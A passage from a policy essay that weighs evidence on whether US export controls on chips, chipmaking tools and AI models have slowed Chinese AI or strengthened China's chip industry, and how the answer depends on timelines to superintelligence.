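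The second premise is the weakest. More customers help a chipmaker only if it can make more chips, and Huawei doesn't have enough memory to do that quickly. The premise would be much stronger if Washington had banned the sale of chips but not the tools to make them.

### The mixed view

The historian Chris Miller, writing in AI Frontiers in July 2025, judged the controls on tools a success but thought the controls on chips had barely slowed Chinese models. He argued that if the Netherlands had let China buy the most advanced chip-printing machines, SMIC would have received its first in 2019 and probably bought many more. With more state money, SMIC would likely have passed Samsung and Intel to become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Instead, Huawei relied on a shell company that illegally obtained more than two million chips from TSMC.

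Miller may be too confident about SMIC, since Samsung and Intel have these machines and still trail TSMC. But anyone who thinks the restrictions sped up Chinese chipmaking as a whole has to explain why SMIC wouldn't have done better with the best machines.

Miller also thinks the chip shortage hurts Chinese companies more when they run models for customers than when they build them. DeepSeek had to limit access to its service after releasing R1, and a Tencent executive warned that a lack of chips could slow the spread of AI. Chinese cloud companies have built almost no AI data centres abroad. Malaysia's government announced a project with 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips and then withdrew the announcement.

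Media reports suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips were sitting unused. Miller blames poorly run data centres, many of them owned by state companies. He suggests that the controls may have encouraged these state companies to buy chips for political reasons, though he calls the evidence weak. If so, the restrictions increased spending without giving good labs more compute.

Building models also depends partly on running them. A reasoning model that learns by trial and error generates huge numbers of answers during training, and income from users helps pay for the next model. A shortage that limits how much labs can run their models today could therefore slow the development of later ones.

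Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). Chinese labs now work with Huawei and Cambricon to make models and chips fit each other, which they had less reason to do when they could buy from Nvidia. Chan also cites plans to raise China's output of advanced wafers from 20,000 to 100,000 a year within one or two years, though the factories would have to do this without the best machines.

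### What the cases have in common

The seven kinds of restriction had very different effects:

| Restriction | Could Chinese companies replace what they lost? | How leaky was it? | How long did it last? | Effort | Progress | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 products with military uses, 2007 | Partly, from other countries | Somewhat | Data cover six years | Research spending and patents rose | Unclear beyond patents | Not measured |
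| Named companies on the Entity List | With difficulty | Somewhat, through unlisted affiliates | Often years | Studies disagree | Sales fell 58% | Not measured |
| Best chipmaking tools, from 2019 | Hardly at all | Little for the best machines, more for older ones | Seven years so far | Chinese toolmakers gained customers | SMIC fits half as many transistors into an area as TSMC | Years behind in chipmaking |
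| Best AI chips, from 2022 | With difficulty, especially for training | Very | Four years so far | More spending and work on efficiency | Models improved about as fast as American ones | Averaged seven months to 2025; no clear growth since |
| Nvidia's H20, 2025 | Partly | Somewhat | About four months | Huawei's output rose, partly for earlier reasons | No visible effect | No visible effect |
| American AI models, from 2024 | Easily as customers, less easily for training data | Very | Two years for OpenAI's ban, 18 days for the US directive | Free offers and new coding tools | Little visible effect | Steady or slightly shorter in early 2026 |
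| Chips rented abroad, November 2026 | With difficulty for training | Unclear | Under three weeks so far | Alibaba plans to train on Chinese chips | Some delays, not all due to the rule | Too early to tell |

Restrictions did the most damage when they covered something China couldn't replace and when few goods leaked through. Chipmaking tools are the clearest case. When companies could find substitutes, as with most of the goods in the 2007 rule, they did more research and lost little business. But the seven cases differ in too many ways to tell which feature mattered most.

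Comparisons within a single case are more useful because fewer other things differ. In two such comparisons, the harm is greater where the substitute is worse. The bans on American models affected everyone in China at once, but ordinary customers could switch to a Chinese chatbot, while labs had no equally good source of training data. Similarly, Chinese chips can already do much of the work of answering users but are poor substitutes in training.

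Leaks in the restrictions weaken both arguments, because a lab that can rent or smuggle Nvidia chips loses less compute and has less reason to buy from Huawei. A short ban may be the worst choice for Washington, since it takes little compute away but shows China that its access could be cut off again. The H20 ban reduced China's compute by less than 2%. Beijing later turned away the much larger supply of H200s that Washington was willing to allow, perhaps partly because of such bans.

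The two sides are also often talking about different companies. Restrictions on a product hurt the companies that buy it, such as AI labs that need chips, and help those that sell a substitute, such as Huawei. The evidence that restrictions speed things up comes mostly from sellers, such as Chinese toolmakers and the suppliers in the 2007 study, while the evidence that they slow things down comes mostly from buyers, such as Tencent and Moonshot. "Chinese AI" includes both groups, so people can disagree about the overall effect even when they agree about the effect on each group.

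### A loss now and a stronger industry later

Sellers may eventually make up for what buyers lost. Suppose that restrictions leave China with a fraction f of the compute it would have had, but that its compute then grows r-fold a year instead of u-fold. It catches up with the unrestricted path after

T = ln(1/f) / ln(r/u) years

For example, suppose that restrictions halve China's compute, and that this compute then grows 3-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. China would reach the level it would have had without restrictions after ln(2) / ln(1.2) ≈ 3.8 years. It would have 28% less compute than without restrictions after two years, but 49% more after six. Whether the policy appears to have slowed China or sped it up would therefore depend on when it was judged.

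The result depends heavily on the growth rates. If compute grew 2.75-fold under restrictions, catching up would take 7.3 years; if it grew 2.6-fold, almost 18. If the shortage left Chinese companies with less money to invest, growth could be slower than without restrictions, in which case China would never catch up.

Forecasts for Huawei suggest that the wait will be long. Epoch AI expects the company to make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Chinese companies tried to buy about 2 million H200s, each roughly as fast as an H100, for delivery in 2026. Huawei's 2030 output would cover what they would have imported that year only if their demand grew by no more than 57 to 73% a year from 2026. Chinese demand could easily grow faster than that, since the four biggest American spenders have raised their capital spending by about 74% a year since 2024. This comparison is rough because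 it leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the chips Huawei would have made anyway.

### Why the verdict depends on when AI becomes decisive

Delaying Chinese labs by a few years could matter a great deal if AI soon gives its first owner a lasting military or economic advantage. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how this idea spread among Biden's officials, who came to believe that human-level AI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever built it first a lasting lead. Anyone who believes this has little reason to worry that restrictions might help Huawei make better chips in 2032.

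Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reprints a January article from Foreign Affairs in which Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student, try to make such assumptions explicit. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence, meaning that it far outpaces humans, or level off for a long time. They also ask whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs and whether China is racing to the frontier. The answers give eight possible worlds. In the four where China is racing, their advice on export controls is roughly this:

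| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches superintelligence | Tighten controls as far as Washington can enforce them | Chip controls are useless if China has its own alternative, but otherwise can buy time |
| AI levels off | Controls are still valuable for slowing China | Controls have less benefit and could even help China win customers abroad |

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) replied in February that progress from scaling had "hit a wall", and that strict controls would therefore shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market for no good reason.

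That premise was out of date within weeks. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored about 11 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than GPT-5, released eight months earlier, which is faster than the previous rate of 14 points a year. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had sped up drastically since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. These developments remove Brookings' main reason for thinking that superintelligence isn't near, though they don't prove that it is.

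Brookings' reply also has a gap that doesn't depend on recent events. It treats superintelligence and hard-to-copy technology as if they came together, but Sullivan and Feldman treat them as separate questions. Even if AI levelled off, they would still want export controls if catching up was hard. Brookings therefore needs to show that catching up is easy. The strong open models it cites from DeepSeek and Alibaba are reasonable evidence, but Moonshot's dependence on rented Nvidia chips suggests that following closely gets harder without American hardware.

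A near date for superintelligence doesn't settle the case for controls either, because the American lead must also be long enough to use. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to a medieval army facing Marines from the Second World War, but Chinese labs are only months behind. A commentary from the Lowy Institute argues that they could reach superintelligence soon after American labs, so the advantage would have to be decisive almost at once.

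Faster progress would make a short lead more valuable, because the same lag in months would be a larger gap in capability. But Amodei also wants American labs to slow down for safety, which would shorten the lag even if Chinese labs got no faster. This gives him another reason to favour controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still supports "holding the line" on them while working with China on safety.

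Sullivan's later article fits less well with accepting a long-term disadvantage for a short-term gain. He writes that the technology contest with China "has no end date". If so, a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s matters as much as a shortage today, and his case depends heavily on the claim that Beijing would have built that industry anyway. Chan's testimony also fits less well with that tradeoff, because he thinks Chinese policymakers care more about using AI throughout the economy than about reaching the most advanced AI first.

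### Progress doesn't prove that the controls failed

Huang, Chatham House and Brookings all use Chinese progress as evidence that the controls have failed or can't work. But Chinese labs would probably have made progress either way, so this is weak evidence. Suppose good Chinese models were 90% likely by now if the controls had slowed the labs by a year, and 95% likely if the controls had done nothing. Someone who started out thinking the two cases equally likely should then raise the chance that the controls did nothing only from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

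Chinese progress does count against the stronger claim that China couldn't build competitive models at all under the controls. FDD fairly replies that this was never the aim and that the controls should "slow, shrink, and degrade" Chinese progress. But its position is very hard to test, because it counts weak or late models as a success for the controls, explains strong ones by saying the controls never aimed to stop all progress, and calls smuggling proof that they "bite".

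*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Huang telling senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Smuggling shows that Chinese buyers want more chips than they can get legally. How much it weakens the controls depends on how many chips get through, and nobody has a good estimate of that number.

FDD also gets an important fact wrong when it says DeepSeek's flagship models relied on A100-generation chips from before the controls or on chips rented abroad. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China under the 2022 rule.

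### Complaints don't prove that they worked

Chinese executives' complaints about the controls are weak evidence that the controls have caused long delays, though people who want tighter controls often quote them. Asia Society notes that these executives call compute their one bottleneck, and concludes that Washington should increase the pressure. But a lab would want more chips even if the controls had delayed it by only a few weeks, and it may also want to excuse a late model or persuade Beijing to allow imports. Suppose its executives would complain 95% of the time if the controls had delayed it by a year, and 80% of the time if they had delayed it by a month. If the two delays were equally likely to begin with, a complaint would raise the chance of the year-long delay from 50% to only about 54%.

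People often cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in this debate, but they sometimes misread him. U.S. Congress (2025) published written answers from a House hearing that cite Liang as saying chip limits hold China back, with Chinese labs needing up to four times as much compute as American ones. But Liang was describing the extra compute needed because of less efficient methods and use of data. Chip controls didn't cause that difference, though a lab that needs more compute for the same result will suffer more from a shortage.

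Liang said separately that chip bans were DeepSeek's main problem. Miller quotes that complaint but still concludes that the controls hadn't seriously slowed Chinese models. Both can be true, because a company can keep up with its rivals despite a painful and expensive shortage.

Tencent blamed chip supply for missing its 2025 spending target, and its accounts support that explanation because they show it had plenty of money left. If a company had a 60% chance of missing its target with plenty of money left under a severe chip shortage, and a 20% chance under a mild one, this evidence would raise the probability of a severe shortage from 50% to 75%. It still wouldn't show how much better Tencent's models would have been with the chips, or how much of the shortage Beijing caused.
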